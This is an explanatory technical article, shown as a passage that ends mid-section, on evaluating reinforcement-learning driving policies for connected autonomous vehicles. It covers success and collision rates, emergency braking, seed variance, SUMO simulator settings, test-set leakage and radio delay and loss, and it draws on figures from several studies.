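# Evaluating reinforcement-learning driving policies for connected autonomous vehicles: success rate, emergency braking and variation between training seeds

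## Background: learned driving policies, connected vehicles and the three measures

A connected autonomous vehicle (CAV) is a self-driving vehicle that exchanges data by radio with other vehicles or roadside equipment. Mixed traffic contains both CAVs and human-driven vehicles, and the penetration rate is the share of CAVs among all the vehicles. Engineers can build the part of a CAV that makes driving decisions using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, usually in a simulator. The result is a policy, a function that maps what the vehicle observes to what it does next. In current work that function is a neural network, and nobody can tell by reading its numerical weights whether it will drive safely.

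Evaluators run a driving policy through simulated traffic many times and count how often the vehicles complete their task and how often they brake hard. They also check how much both figures vary between training runs. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) reviews about 100 papers that used the driving simulator CARLA and lists success rate and collision rate among the most common measures.

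### How trial and error produces a driving policy

*SIGN-MAPPO* (Fan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) simulates CAVs approaching a junction without traffic lights while human-driven cars approach from the other sides. The main test has a four-arm junction and 90 arriving vehicles, half of them CAVs. The human drivers are hesitant, ordinary or aggressive in equal numbers. The first CAV in each lane makes a decision every tenth of a second over the last 55 m before the stop line. At 50 km/h, it covers that distance in about four seconds, enough time for about 40 decisions.

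Each decision starts from an observation, which here contains the CAV's own position, speed, acceleration, distance to the stop line, waiting time, lane and intended turn, plus its latest record of the same data for each other vehicle. The policy then picks an action, either Stop (stay behind the line) or Go. The simulator moves the traffic forward and returns a reward, a single number used to rate what has just happened. Fan and colleagues calculate the reward by adding up eight components. For instance, a CAV gains reward for clearing the junction and for yielding to a longer conflicting queue, and loses it for delay, a risky Go or a collision. An episode is one simulated drive from a starting situation to success, failure or a time limit. In their set-up, it can last up to 6,000 steps, or ten minutes.

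Other researchers divide the same kind of task differently. Teng, Li and Huang (2026), in *CARGO*, let CAVs merge from a motorway ramp. Their observation covers the vehicle itself and up to four neighbours within 150 m, and the policy chooses among five actions: change lane left, change lane right, accelerate, slow down or hold speed. The reward at each step is a weighted sum,

r = w_c·r_c + w_v·r_v + w_h·r_h + w_m·r_m

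in which r_c is −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, r_v rises from 0 at the lowest permitted speed to 1 at the highest, r_h turns negative when the gap to the car ahead is shorter than a chosen following time, and r_m penalises a car that is still on the ramp near its end.

Training adjusts the network to maximise the return, which is the discounted sum of rewards over the whole episode, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The discount factor γ is just below 1, so later rewards count for less. Fan and colleagues set γ to 0.99. At ten decisions a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of an immediate one.

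Their algorithm belongs to a common family that uses two networks, the policy and a critic, which estimates the return to expect from the present situation. If the CAV chooses Go and the return is higher than the critic's estimate, the update makes Go more probable in similar situations. A lower return makes it less probable. Because large jumps tend to destabilise training, a clipping rule removes any benefit from shifting an action's probability by more than 20% in one round of updates. The policy also has to try actions at random sometimes to discover better ones. Over 300 training episodes, the mean time to cross the junction fell from above 70 s to between 35 and 40 s. A training run is the whole process from an untrained network to a finished one.

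A policy may behave differently after training. In *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), the policies collided less when deployed than in training because they no longer varied their actions at random.

### What the radio link adds

A vehicle's own sensors cannot detect what is behind a lorry or around a street corner, but connected autonomous vehicles (CAVs) can extend their view by sharing information over radio. In *Shared Information-Based Safe And Efficient Behavior Planning For Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), each CAV uses three sources of information: its own cameras and laser scanner, the actions of neighbouring CAVs, and processed camera and laser data from the CAVs directly ahead. In more recent designs, vehicles also share their intentions, meaning what they are about to do.

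CAVs can benefit greatly from sharing their intentions. Parada, Yu and Angeloudis (2026), in *IntNet*, tested a lane merge with three CAVs and two human-driven cars. All the CAVs reached their destinations in 10.3% of test episodes without communication and in 93.2% with shared intentions. Three older methods, which mainly share what the vehicles currently observe, had success rates between 10.5% and 66.1%, so communication alone does not explain the gain. At a junction the effect was smaller, a rise from 65.3% to 89.7%.

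Human-driven cars in the junction example transmit nothing. A roadside unit tracks them and broadcasts their positions and speeds, and each CAV has to infer from a car's recent motion whether its driver is going to pull out. Messages can also arrive late or get lost, in which case the CAV uses the last valid record, so two CAVs may have different information about the same car. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 2.5 m in 180 ms, the longest delay that Fan and colleagues tried. When they delayed or dropped vehicle-state messages, completion and collision rates hardly changed, but vehicles waited longer, and crossing times rose by one to two times their normal standard deviation between episodes.

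The meaning of "penetration rate" can differ between papers, so its definition needs checking in each one. In *Ramp Metering Control via Hybrid State Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a study of traffic signals on motorway ramps, Mehamlia, Farhi and Bouali (2026) use it to mean the share of vehicles that report their position and speed, whether or not a computer drives them.

Researchers often train several CAVs together, since the right decision for one depends on what the others do. Hua, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles Control*, describe a problem with training each vehicle separately. Each one treats the others as part of its surroundings, which keep changing because the others are learning too. Joint training is also difficult because there are many combined actions. Four CAVs with five actions each have 5⁴ = 625 at every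 step. A common compromise, which Fan and colleagues use, is to give all CAVs the same network and pool their experience during training, while each CAV drives using only the information it has.

The CAVs' separate decisions can still conflict, for example when two CAVs on crossing routes both choose Go. Fan and colleagues therefore add a safety layer, a rule-based component that changes Go to Stop when routes and estimated times conflict. It overrode about 40% of the policy's decisions early in training and still overrode 20–25% by the end. Scores for this system therefore reflect the policy and the safety layer together.

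### Three measures

The success rate is the share of episodes, or of vehicles, that meet a stated definition of completing the task. A low collision rate does not establish that vehicles completed the task, because a car that never leaves the stop line also avoids collisions. In Fan and colleagues' junction tests, a rival learned controller had no collisions but cleared only 92.56% of vehicles within the time limit. Their own system cleared 97.53%, with collisions for 0.10%. A high success rate does not guarantee safety either. In a stress test with heavy traffic and abrupt manoeuvres by human drivers, the same system cleared 100% of vehicles, but 8.42% of them had a collision. Definitions of success also differ between papers. *Brain-SAD* (2026), for example, counts an episode as a success if it ends without a collision.

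Emergency braking shows how close traffic came to danger, even in drives that ended well. An emergency braking event is one continuous stretch of braking harder than a stated threshold. To stop from speed v within distance d, a car needs a steady deceleration of v²/2d. A CAV travelling at 50 km/h that decides on Stop at the start of the 55 m zone needs a gentle 1.8 m/s². If it changes from Go to Stop with 20 m left, it needs 4.8 m/s², about half the acceleration of gravity. Late decisions therefore lead to harder braking even when nobody crashes. *Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction* (2026) describes a model that predicted another car's lane change three to four seconds ahead, so the self-driving car could brake early to open a safe gap. Hard braking can still be the correct response to a bad situation. The system of Han and colleagues, for example,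 made an emergency stop only when no normal action was safe. A count of emergency braking events is best read as a count of situations that came close to danger, whoever caused them.

Seed variance is the variance of a measure between policies that differ only in their training seeds, and it indicates how reliable the training method is. The training seed is a number that fixes the random choices in the network's initial weights, the exploratory actions and the traffic, so a different seed gives a different policy. Suppose one method yields success rates of 96, 95, 97, 96 and 61% in five runs, and another yields 89, 90, 88, 89 and 89%. Both average 89%, but the first method occasionally produces a bad policy. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) reports a similar problem at the hardest level of a simulated driving task, where two methods earned similar typical returns but one had a small number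 of catastrophic seeds.

Designers write the training reward to encourage good driving, but it does not cover all this, mainly because it combines everything into one sum. In the merging reward of Teng and colleagues, a collision subtracts w_c once, while driving at top speed adds w_v at every step. If w_c is 100 times w_v, then without discounting, 100 steps at top speed cancel out one collision. The weights also change from task to task. In the junction task, Parada and colleagues weight a collision five times as heavily as an arrival, but in the lane merge they weight the two equally, so totals from the two tasks are not on the same scale. The 2023 reward of Han and colleagues consisted of average speed and comfort, with no term for collisions, because a separate check was supposed to prevent them.

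Counting collisions directly avoids this difficulty. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* compares three safety rewards by collisions per kilometre near the end of training. One produced 0.38–0.64 and the others 1.12–1.41. The policies with fewer collisions also drove more slowly, at 38–40% of the speed limit compared with 47–51% for the others, and a single reward total would have hidden this trade-off. Even a large penalty for collisions only discourages them. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoopDistill* that a learned correction can help one vehicle move forward while closing the gap another needs. A good reward curve from a single run also doesn't show how a policy trained with a different seed would perform.

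### One policy or a training method

A score can describe one trained policy or the method that produced it, and many misreadings come from confusing the two. A company that wants to put a particular network into its cars needs to know how that network performs with its weights frozen. Researchers who propose a new reward or network design are making a claim about a method. Testing a single policy, however thoroughly, cannot support that claim, because the method produces a different policy each time it is used.

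Fan and colleagues kept the trained parameters fixed and ran 45 test episodes, so their 97.53% applies only to that policy. Mehamlia and colleagues trained each of their network designs once. They state that their standard deviations describe variation between 50 test scenarios, not between training runs, and that varying the traffic from episode to episode within a run is no substitute for repeating the run. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* repeats training with five seeds on each of two maps for every reward it compares.

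The word "seed" by itself is therefore ambiguous. An evaluation seed fixes the random traffic in a test episode and leaves the policy unchanged. The seeds 2026, 2027 and 2028 in the junction study are evaluation seeds, with 15 episodes each, but they could be mistaken for three training runs. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) lists the two kinds separately. For its hardest driving task, it reports ten training seeds and tests each resulting policy in 50 episodes, using evaluation seeds 10000 to 10049. The 500 episodes cover only ten policies. More evaluation seeds would give more precise results for those ten, but no results for a policy trained with another seed.

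An evaluation seed does not always reproduce a drive exactly. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) reports that five runs in CARLA with the same set-up and traffic seed produced two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched until a collision, after which the simulator's physics calculations diverged.

An evaluator starts by fixing the simulator, the traffic and the radio conditions, since every later number depends on them. Before the first test drive, the evaluator also defines success and an emergency braking event in writing, so that nobody can choose the definitions to suit the results. The evaluator then decides how many episodes each policy needs and how many times to repeat the training. It makes sense to ask whether one method is safer than another only after both numbers are set. The evaluator reports rare failures alongside the average, which would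 otherwise hide them, and finally judges how far the scores apply to real roads.

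## Setting up the test: simulator, traffic and communication

A policy's success rate or collision rate depends on the mix of traffic situations in the test, so readers need to know that mix to interpret the rate. Suppose a policy succeeds in 99% of drives in light traffic and 80% in heavy traffic. If one test drive in ten has heavy traffic, the overall success rate is 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 80 = 97.1%. If half of the drives do, it is 89.5%.

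Muyang Fan (2025), in *Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured collision rates on a network of 14 junctions in SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility), an open-source traffic simulator. A learned policy drove the self-driving cars at junctions without traffic lights. With 7,897 vehicles, 20% of them self-driving, 1.58% of vehicles collided when 12 junctions had no lights, and 3.14% when four had none. With 80% self-driving vehicles, the rates were 0.60% and 1.06%. Cutting demand to 5,911 vehicles usually reduced collisions, but when ten junctions had no lights and 60% of vehicles were self-driving, the rate rose from 0.79% to 0.95%. Fan trained a new policy for each setting, so small reversals like this may come from chance differences between training runs.

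An evaluator fixes and reports the road layout, the demand, the penetration rate, the human-driver model, message delay and loss, the time step and the episode limit. Planned demand can differ from the traffic that the policy meets. SUMO's *Statistic Output* page lists separate counts for vehicles loaded, vehicles inserted and vehicles still waiting to enter when the simulation ends. Many vehicles may never enter a jammed network, so the evaluator reports the number inserted.

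The episode limit matters because longer drives leave more time for a collision. If collisions happen at a constant rate λ, the share of episodes of length T with no collision is e^(−λT). At one collision per 100 minutes, 99% of one-minute episodes are collision-free, but only 90.5% of ten-minute episodes are.

### Models of human drivers

Simulators usually move human-driven cars with a formula. A common one is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets a car's acceleration to

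a·[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²], with s\* = s₀ + max(0, vT + vΔv/(2√(ab))).

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the driver's desired speed, s the gap to the car ahead and s\* the driver's desired gap. The desired gap depends on a minimum gap s₀, a time gap T and the closing speed Δv. The constants a and b limit acceleration and braking, and δ sets how early the driver eases off near the desired speed. At a steady 8 m/s with s₀ = 2.5 m, a driver with T = 1 s wants a gap of 10.5 m, and one with T = 0.5 s wants 6.5 m. A car merging into this gap has 4 m less room in the second case, so changing T alone can make an easy merge difficult.

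SUMO instead uses the Krauss model by default, which has a parameter σ for driver imperfection. Neither model reproduces human driving closely. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) found that SUMO reached 86.9% of the realism score of the best simulator learned from recorded traffic. That percentage overstates SUMO's realism, because even random movement scores well above zero on this kind of scale. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 0.41 for cars that move at random, 0.67 for IDM and 0.80 for the recorded human traffic itself. This places IDM about two thirds of the way from random movement to real driving.

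### Testing a policy in unfamiliar traffic

A policy trained among identical, predictable drivers can learn to depend on how those drivers behave. *Autonomous Vehicle Decision and Control through Reinforcement Learning with Traffic Flow Randomization* (Lin, Xie and Liu, 2024) tested for this in SUMO on a two-lane motorway and at a merge. Policies were trained in three kinds of traffic. The first used IDM with fixed parameters. In the second, called high-fidelity, nearby cars planned a new path every half second. In the third, every IDM car drew its own parameters at random, including its time gap (0.5 to 1.5 s), its top speed (26 to 34 km/h) and how readily it changed lanes. Each policy was then tested for 1,000 episodes in all three kinds of traffic, and an episode counted as a success if it ended without a collision.

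| Test traffic | Policy from fixed traffic | Policy from high-fidelity traffic | Policy from randomised traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, fixed | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Motorway, high-fidelity | 98.9% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Motorway, randomised | 80.4% | 89.0% | 99.4% |
| Merge, fixed | 98.5% | 76.4% | 91.6% |
| Merge, high-fidelity | 95.2% | 97.5% | 98.2% |
| Merge, randomised | 56.0% | 66.7% | 99.3% |

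On the motorway, all three policies are almost perfect in fixed traffic, so that test cannot distinguish them. In randomised traffic they differ by up to 19 percentage points, but this comparison favours the third policy, which was trained in randomised traffic. High-fidelity traffic was new to both the first and third policies, and there the motorway gap between them is only one point. The gap widened when Lin and colleagues made the high-fidelity traffic denser by raising the inflow from 0.14 to 0.20 vehicles per second. The first policy, trained in fixed traffic, fell from 98.9% to 66.5%, while the third stayed at 99.9%.

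Randomised training also had a drawback at the merge, where its policy scored 91.6% in fixed traffic, compared with 98.5% for the policy trained in fixed traffic. Much of the benefit of randomising came from varying top speed. When Lin and colleagues randomised everything except top speed, success at the merge in randomised traffic fell from 99.3% to 65.0%. Each result comes from a single trained policy, so some of the smaller differences could change if the training were repeated.

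The same effect appears in more recent policies with far more training. Distelzweig and colleagues trained policies by self-play, in which copies of one policy drive all the cars, for 100 billion steps of vehicle experience. The policy with the simpler reward caused almost no collisions among its own copies but about ten times as many among IDM drivers, and longer training did not remove the difference. IDM traffic was familiar to the policies in the 2024 study but not to these, so the drop in performance seems to come from the mismatch between training and test traffic rather than from IDM being especially hard.

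The choice of test situations can reverse a ranking. Distelzweig and colleagues scored planners from 0 to 100 on reaching the goal without a crash and on driving quality. In 1,000 randomly chosen scenes with IDM traffic, a rule-based planner beat the self-play policy, 63.7 to 58.8. In 1,000 scenes chosen for heavy interaction between vehicles, the self-play policy won, 46.7 to 24.0. The self-play policy's lowest score, 38.8, came when the other cars replayed recorded human drives. Such cars do not react to the tested vehicle, so some crashes occur that a real driver would have prevented by braking.

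An evaluator should therefore test with several driver models, including at least one not used in training, and report each result separately, because an average would again depend on the mix of models.

### SUMO settings that change safety results

With its default settings, SUMO can record collisions that did not happen and miss ones that did. According to SUMO's *Safety* page, the simulator registers a collision whenever the gap between two cars on the same stretch of road falls below the follower's minimum gap, which is 2.5 m by default. This check is meant to catch faults in the default driver model, which should never come that close. SUMO therefore also records a collision when a learned policy stops safely 2 m behind a queue. Setting `--collision.mingap-factor` to 0 limits the count to physical contact.

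At junctions, by contrast, SUMO's default settings can miss collisions. SUMO checks for overlapping vehicles inside a junction only if the user sets `--collision.check-junctions`, and it never registers collisions at junctions of the type "unregulated". A policy could therefore drive through crossing traffic and still have a collision rate of zero.

After a collision, SUMO by default "teleports" the follower to the next road section on its route. The car can then drive on to its destination, and a script that counts arrivals will record a success. Other settings remove both cars, issue a warning or do nothing. With `--collision.stoptime`, the cars first stand in the road for a while, where others may hit them. SUMO can also teleport cars that are stuck in a jam, in the wrong lane or waiting for a gap in priority traffic. A car whose driving policy is too cautious to pull out may therefore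 be moved past the situation it was supposed to handle. The statistics file lists the number of teleports by cause, as well as the numbers of collisions and emergency stops. Its trip averages leave out vehicles that never arrived, unless the user sets `--tripinfo-output.write-unfinished`.

The most serious problem with testing a learned policy in SUMO is that the simulator corrects unsafe commands. A program controls a SUMO car through an interface called TraCI, for example by setting its speed. According to a 2021 reply in the sumo-user mailing list thread *A question about setSpeed command*, this speed acts only as an upper bound because the safety features stay active. If a policy sets a speed of 14 m/s towards a stationary car, SUMO slows the vehicle and no collision occurs, so the policy looks safe even though the simulator prevented the crash.

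SUMO's *Change Vehicle State* page describes how to switch this off with a "speed mode", a sum of numbers that each stand for one check:

- 1 keeps the car to the speed that the driver model considers safe.
- 2 and 4 enforce the car's maximum acceleration and maximum braking.
- 8 enforces right of way on the approach to a junction, and 16 makes the car brake for red lights.
- 32 and 64 work in reverse: adding them turns off right of way inside junctions and the speed limit.

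The default, 31, leaves every check on. Mode 96 turns them all off, while mode 0 leaves the last two active. But mode 96 also lifts the limits on acceleration and braking, so a car could stop harder than any real car can, which would hide collisions again. For most tests of a policy, mode 102 (2 + 4 + 32 + 64) is a better choice because it keeps those physical limits and turns off the other checks. A 2022 reply in the sumo-user mailing list's *How to change the value of default speed mode* thread says that only a TraCI call can set the mode. The test program must therefore make this call for each CAV as it enters, and any vehicle it misses stays protected by the default checks.

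Lane changes have a similar setting. The default, 1621, lets SUMO start lane changes itself and enforces safe gaps when the policy commands a change. Mode 0 turns off both.

In an early example of this set-up, *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019) disabled SUMO's safety mechanisms for the learned vehicle but kept them for the human-driven cars. The learned policy had collisions in 2–4% of the 100 drives in each condition, while SUMO's own driver had none. Leaving the mechanisms on would probably have hidden much of that difference.

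If the real vehicle will have a safety layer, the test should include it. SUMO's checks are a poor substitute because they use the simulator's exact position data for every car. A simple way to detect any remaining interference from these checks is to log the policy's commanded speed and the car's actual speed. If the two differ by more than the acceleration limits can explain, the simulator has overridden the policy's command.

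The human-driven cars normally keep their safety checks on, so they rarely cause a crash and often brake to avoid one. SUMO has parameters that make them misjudge distances, run red lights or ignore right of way with a chosen probability. An evaluator can use these to add ordinary human error to the traffic, which is separate from constructing deliberately dangerous scenarios.

The time step also affects safety. All SUMO cars choose their speed from the situation one step earlier, so the step is their shortest reaction time. With the default of 1 s, a car at 50 km/h travels 13.9 m before it can respond, and a driver whose time gap T is below 1 s may hit the car ahead only because of the step length. A step of 0.1 s avoids this but lets simulated human drivers react faster than real ones. Setting `actionStepLength` fixes this by making human-driven cars decide less often than the simulation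 updates. It must be a multiple of the time step and should not exceed the driver's time gap.

| Setting | SUMO default | Setting for a safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Distance that counts as a collision | Below the minimum gap (2.5 m) | Contact only (`--collision.mingap-factor 0`) |
| Collisions inside junctions | Not checked | Checked, with no "unregulated" junctions |
| After a collision | Follower teleports | Both cars removed; failure recorded at once |
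| Other teleports | Vehicle continues its trip | Counted by cause and treated as failures |
| Speed mode of each CAV | 31 | 102, or another stated value |
| Lane-change mode of each CAV | 1621 | 0, or another stated value |
| Time step | 1 s | 0.1 s or shorter |
| Decision interval of human drivers | Same as the time step | Set separately and reported |
| Trip statistics | Arrived vehicles only | Unfinished vehicles included |

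### Keeping test scenarios out of training

A policy may do well in scenarios it has practised and badly in new ones, so the evaluator divides the scenarios into three sets before training begins. The policy learns from the training set. The developers use the tuning set to choose, for example, the reward weights or which saved version of the network to keep. The evaluator uses the test set only for the final score.

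Choosing a version of a policy by its test-set results inflates its score, even if the policy never trains on the test set. Suppose a developer saves 20 versions of a policy, each with a true success rate of 90%, and tests each one for 100 episodes. Chance alone gives each result a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the results vary independently, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 95–96% on average, although that version is no better than the others.

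A simulator can also mix training and test scenarios without warning. MetaDrive, a driving simulator that generates its own roads and traffic, holds a numbered pool of scenarios and picks one by dividing the seed by the pool size and taking the remainder. *Seeing Before Colliding* explains that with the default pool of 100, the supposedly new test seeds 10000 to 10019 load scenarios 0 to 19, which were already used in training. The researchers enlarged the pool to 10,000 and reported their results as held-out, but 10000 divided by 10,000 also leaves a remainder of 0, so the same seeds still loaded scenarios 0 to 19. Their later paper, *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL*, corrects this and states that all its MetaDrive results come from within the training pool.

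The seed a test script requests is therefore weak evidence of what the simulator ran. It is safer to log the scenario number the simulator loads, or the starting positions of all vehicles, and search the training logs for matches.

The later paper reports a second fault, which is that MetaDrive can redraw the traffic at every reset, whatever the scenario seed, so two policies with the same seed may face different cars. The researchers fixed the traffic and started a fresh simulator for each episode, which also lets them compare policies on paired traffic seeds. *Driver Dojo* (2022), an older benchmark built to test driving policies in new situations, avoids this problem by using one master generator to produce a new map seed and a new traffic seed after every reset. The same master seed therefore always gives the same sequence of tests, however the vehicle drives. But changing the number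 of traffic situations per map also changes the maps, so the evaluator has to record the pool settings along with the seed.

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) splits its data carefully. Before training anything, its researchers randomly divided recorded scenes from Singapore into 3,200 for training and 800 for testing. The policy practised only in artificial scenes, and the researchers fitted the traffic density of those scenes to only the 3,200 training scenes. They then trained a classifier to tell the artificial scenes from the test scenes. It scored 0.993 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so the practice scenes were clearly not copies of the test scenes. However, the training and test recordings come from the same district, so the test result applies to new traffic on familiar roads.

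Every split tests a policy only on the conditions that differ between training and test. New seeds with the same roads and driver model produce only new arrangements of familiar traffic. The motorway policy that scored 100% in fixed traffic would have passed a test of that kind, and its weakness appeared only when the drivers changed. A claim about new roads, denser traffic or other kinds of driver needs a test set with roads, densities or drivers that were absent from training.

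### Delayed and lost messages as test factors

Tests of connected vehicles need realistic radio faults, because a policy that relies on perfect messages may fail when messages are imperfect. Smith, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles*, measured delays of 10–20 ms between their one-tenth-scale test cars. They give a range of 50–200 ms for real vehicle networks, where congestion, handovers between transmitters and security checks add delay. A test that copies the laboratory delays would therefore be too easy.

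The age of the information a car receives depends on how often messages are sent as well as on the delay. The test cars sent a message every 200 ms. With a 20 ms delay, the latest information can be 220 ms old just before the next message arrives, and a car at 50 km/h moves 3.1 m in that time. Each lost message adds another 200 ms. If 30% of messages are lost independently, the chance of losing two particular messages in a row is 0.3² = 9%. After two losses in a row, the information can be 620 ms old, in which time the car moves 8.6 m. Real losses often come in bursts, for instance while a lorry blocks the signal, which makes long gaps more common than they would be with independent losses.

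In simulation, Smith and colleagues tested fixed delays of one, two and five time steps and a delay that varied between zero and five. Over 50 test episodes, their system, which includes a safety layer, had 0 collisions with a one-step delay, 2 with two steps, 1 with five steps and 0 with the varying delay. At a delay of two steps, an earlier method trained without accounting for delay had 15 collisions, and a version of their own system without the safety layer had 42. These large differences between systems are convincing, but the differences between delays are too small to rank the delays, because two collisions in 50 episodes could easily be chance.

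The researchers trained a separate policy for each delay, so the figures also don't show how a single policy performs as the delay grows. The highest reward, 161.9, came with the longest delay, while the shortest delay gave 120.2. Older information should not make driving easier, so the separate training is a likelier explanation for the difference. To measure sensitivity to delay, an evaluator should freeze one policy and run it at every delay.

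A test without any radio is also useful. When Smith and colleagues switched communication off, the safety layer's intervention rate rose from 11.4% to 18.7%. The test also provides a baseline for runs with bad messages, since a policy that does worse with bad messages than with none needs a rule for ignoring them.

*Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control of CAVs in Mixed Traffic* (Cai and Bouroche, 2024) describes a simple way to test the effect of packet loss. Five CAVs followed a human-driven car along a single lane in SUMO for 60 seconds, and each CAV used the last message it had received whenever a new one failed to arrive. As the loss rate went from 10% to 30% and 50%, a congestion index rose from 1.25 to 1.33 and 1.45 for the best controller, and from 1.39 to 1.52 and 1.68 for the weakest. The paper does not report a run without packet loss, so the effect of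 the first 10% is unknown. The simulation also treated delay as negligible, although delay and packet loss make each other worse.

A fuller test combines delay and message loss. For example, delays of 0, 50, 100 and 200 ms and losses of 0, 10, 30 and 50% give 16 combinations, and a 17th condition has no radio. The same frozen policy drives in the same traffic in all 17. The time step has to be short enough to represent the delays, because a simulation that updates every 100 ms will round a 50 ms delay to 0 or 100 ms. The evaluator also reports whether losses are independent or come in bursts, and whether a vehicle that misses a message keeps the old data, extrapolates from it or falls back on its own sensors.

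## Defining and computing the success rate

Researchers calculate the success rate in different ways. Delavari and colleagues, who found 95 different evaluation measures in their review, describe it as the percentage of episodes or routes completed without failure. This description does not specify which events count as failures, how long a vehicle has to finish, or which vehicles are counted when an episode contains many.

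### Counting episodes or counting vehicles

In a test with E episodes, let N_e be the number of vehicles in episode e and n_e the number of them that succeed. The per-vehicle success rate pools the vehicles of all episodes:

S_vehicle = (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_E) / (N₁ + N₂ + … + N_E)

The per-episode success rate counts an episode only if every vehicle in it succeeds:

S_episode = (number of episodes in which n_e = N_e) / E

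The per-vehicle success rate cannot be calculated from the per-episode rate alone, or vice versa. For example, an evaluation with 45 episodes of 90 vehicles each has 4,050 vehicles in all. If one vehicle fails in each episode, the per-vehicle rate is 4,005/4,050 = 98.9% and the per-episode rate is zero. If all 45 failures happen in one jammed episode, the per-vehicle rate is still 98.9%, but the per-episode rate is 44/45 = 97.8%.

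Per-episode rates also fall as the number of vehicles grows. If each vehicle succeeds independently with probability p, all N of them succeed with probability p^N. With p = 99%, every vehicle succeeds in 96% of four-vehicle episodes but only 40% of 90-vehicle episodes. The drop is usually smaller in practice because failures tend to cluster, as when a stopped car blocks the cars behind it. Per-episode rates from a four-vehicle test and a 90-vehicle test are still not comparable.

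Fang and colleagues state what each of their measures is averaged over. Their system, CoopDistill, adds learned corrections to a planner and coordinates CAVs at a merge, a roundabout and a junction. An episode succeeds if all vehicles, including the human-driven ones, clear the area in time without colliding, leaving the road or exceeding the cars' physical limits. The success and collision rates are averages over episodes, while the share of vehicles cleared pools the vehicles from all episodes. The choice affects the result because scenes contain between six and twelve vehicles. If three of six vehicles clear one scene and all twelve clear another, pooling gives 15/18 = 83%, while averaging the two scenes' percentages gives 75%.

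In one roundabout experiment, a first-come-first-served rule succeeded in 47.9% of episodes but cleared 80.8% of vehicles. Counting vehicles instead of episodes can even reverse a ranking. A planner that simulates bargaining between vehicles succeeded in 98.3% of episodes and cleared 99.4% of vehicles, while a learned policy succeeded in fewer episodes (97.1%) but cleared more vehicles (99.7%). Each method ran for 480 episodes with eight to ten vehicles, so the planner failed in 8 episodes and left about 26 vehicles stuck, roughly three per failure. The learned policy failed in 14 episodes and left about 13 vehicles stuck, roughly one per failure.

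The evaluator also decides which vehicles count towards success. Parada and colleagues count an episode as a success if all CAVs arrive and as a collision if at least one CAV crashes. In their lane merge, a CAV could therefore cut in and leave a human-driven car stranded, and the episode could still count as a success. Fang and colleagues would count that episode as a failure. They also count an episode as a failure if two human-driven cars crash into each other, but they leave such crashes out of their collision rate.

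The choice of denominator also matters when a jam at the entrance keeps vehicles out. If a test schedules 90 vehicles, but only 60 enter and 57 of those finish, the success rate is 95% when computed over the vehicles that entered and 63% over those scheduled. Dividing by the number scheduled is safer, because a policy could otherwise score higher by blocking the entrance.

### Success, collision, timeout and leaving the road

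A drive can end in success, in a collision, off the road, or with the time running out. If each drive goes into exactly one category, the shares add up:

success + collision + off-road + timeout = 100%

A vehicle can be classified by its first failure, so one that hits another and then slides off the road counts as a collision. Subtracting the collision rate from 100% gives the combined rate of successes, off-road exits and timeouts, which equals the success rate only if no vehicle leaves the road or runs out of time.

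Each category needs a numerical threshold. In the papers that Delavari and colleagues reviewed, some researchers end an episode when the car strays 2–3 m from its path, or when it has hardly moved for 30–60 seconds. Time limits range from 8 seconds for crossing a junction to 300 seconds for a whole route. Some researchers also count a traffic violation, such as running a red light, as a failure.

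The same driving can count as a success or a failure depending on the time limit. Cao and Yun (2022), in *Self-Awareness Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Road Traffic Junction Driving*, gave a car 13 seconds to turn left at a junction and drive 25 m further. Fan and colleagues let each episode at their junction run for 600 seconds. A car that waits 20 seconds for a safe gap fails the first test but can easily pass the second.

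Training can produce a vehicle that avoids collisions by never moving. In *Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Lifshits, Bilik and Katz, 2026), a car gains 50 points for crossing, loses 300 for a collision and loses 5 for each time step in which neither happens, for up to 50 steps. Without the 5-point penalty, standing still would earn nothing, and trying to cross with a probability p of crashing would earn 50(1 − p) − 300p on average. Standing still would then be better whenever p is above 1/7, or about 14%. Policies crash often early in training, so they could easily learn never to move.

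With the charge, standing still for the whole episode scores −250. Going scores 15 − 350p on average, ignoring discounting, which is better than −250 until p reaches about 76%. The charge therefore discourages standing still, but it also makes a very risky crossing score better than never crossing. An evaluator has to measure both kinds of failure because a reward that reduces one can increase the other.

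Cao and Yun measured both. They tested three standard learning algorithms, each for 10,000 episodes, and called the share of episodes with neither success nor collision the freezing rate. These were the results at a roundabout:

| Algorithm | Collision | Success | Freezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 7.20% | 46.35% | 46.45% |
| DQN | 14.70% | 33.99% | 51.31% |
| PPO | 20.47% | 74.42% | 5.11% |

A2C had the lowest collision rate and PPO the highest, but PPO had by far the highest success rate because the other two froze in about half of their episodes. Cao and Yun then improved DQN with an attention mechanism, a network component that gives more weight to the most relevant nearby cars. This raised the success rate at the roundabout to 83.92%. At a junction, it cut the collision rate by 42 percentage points, from 56.88% to 14.57%, but the success rate rose by only 23 points because freezing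 rose by 19.

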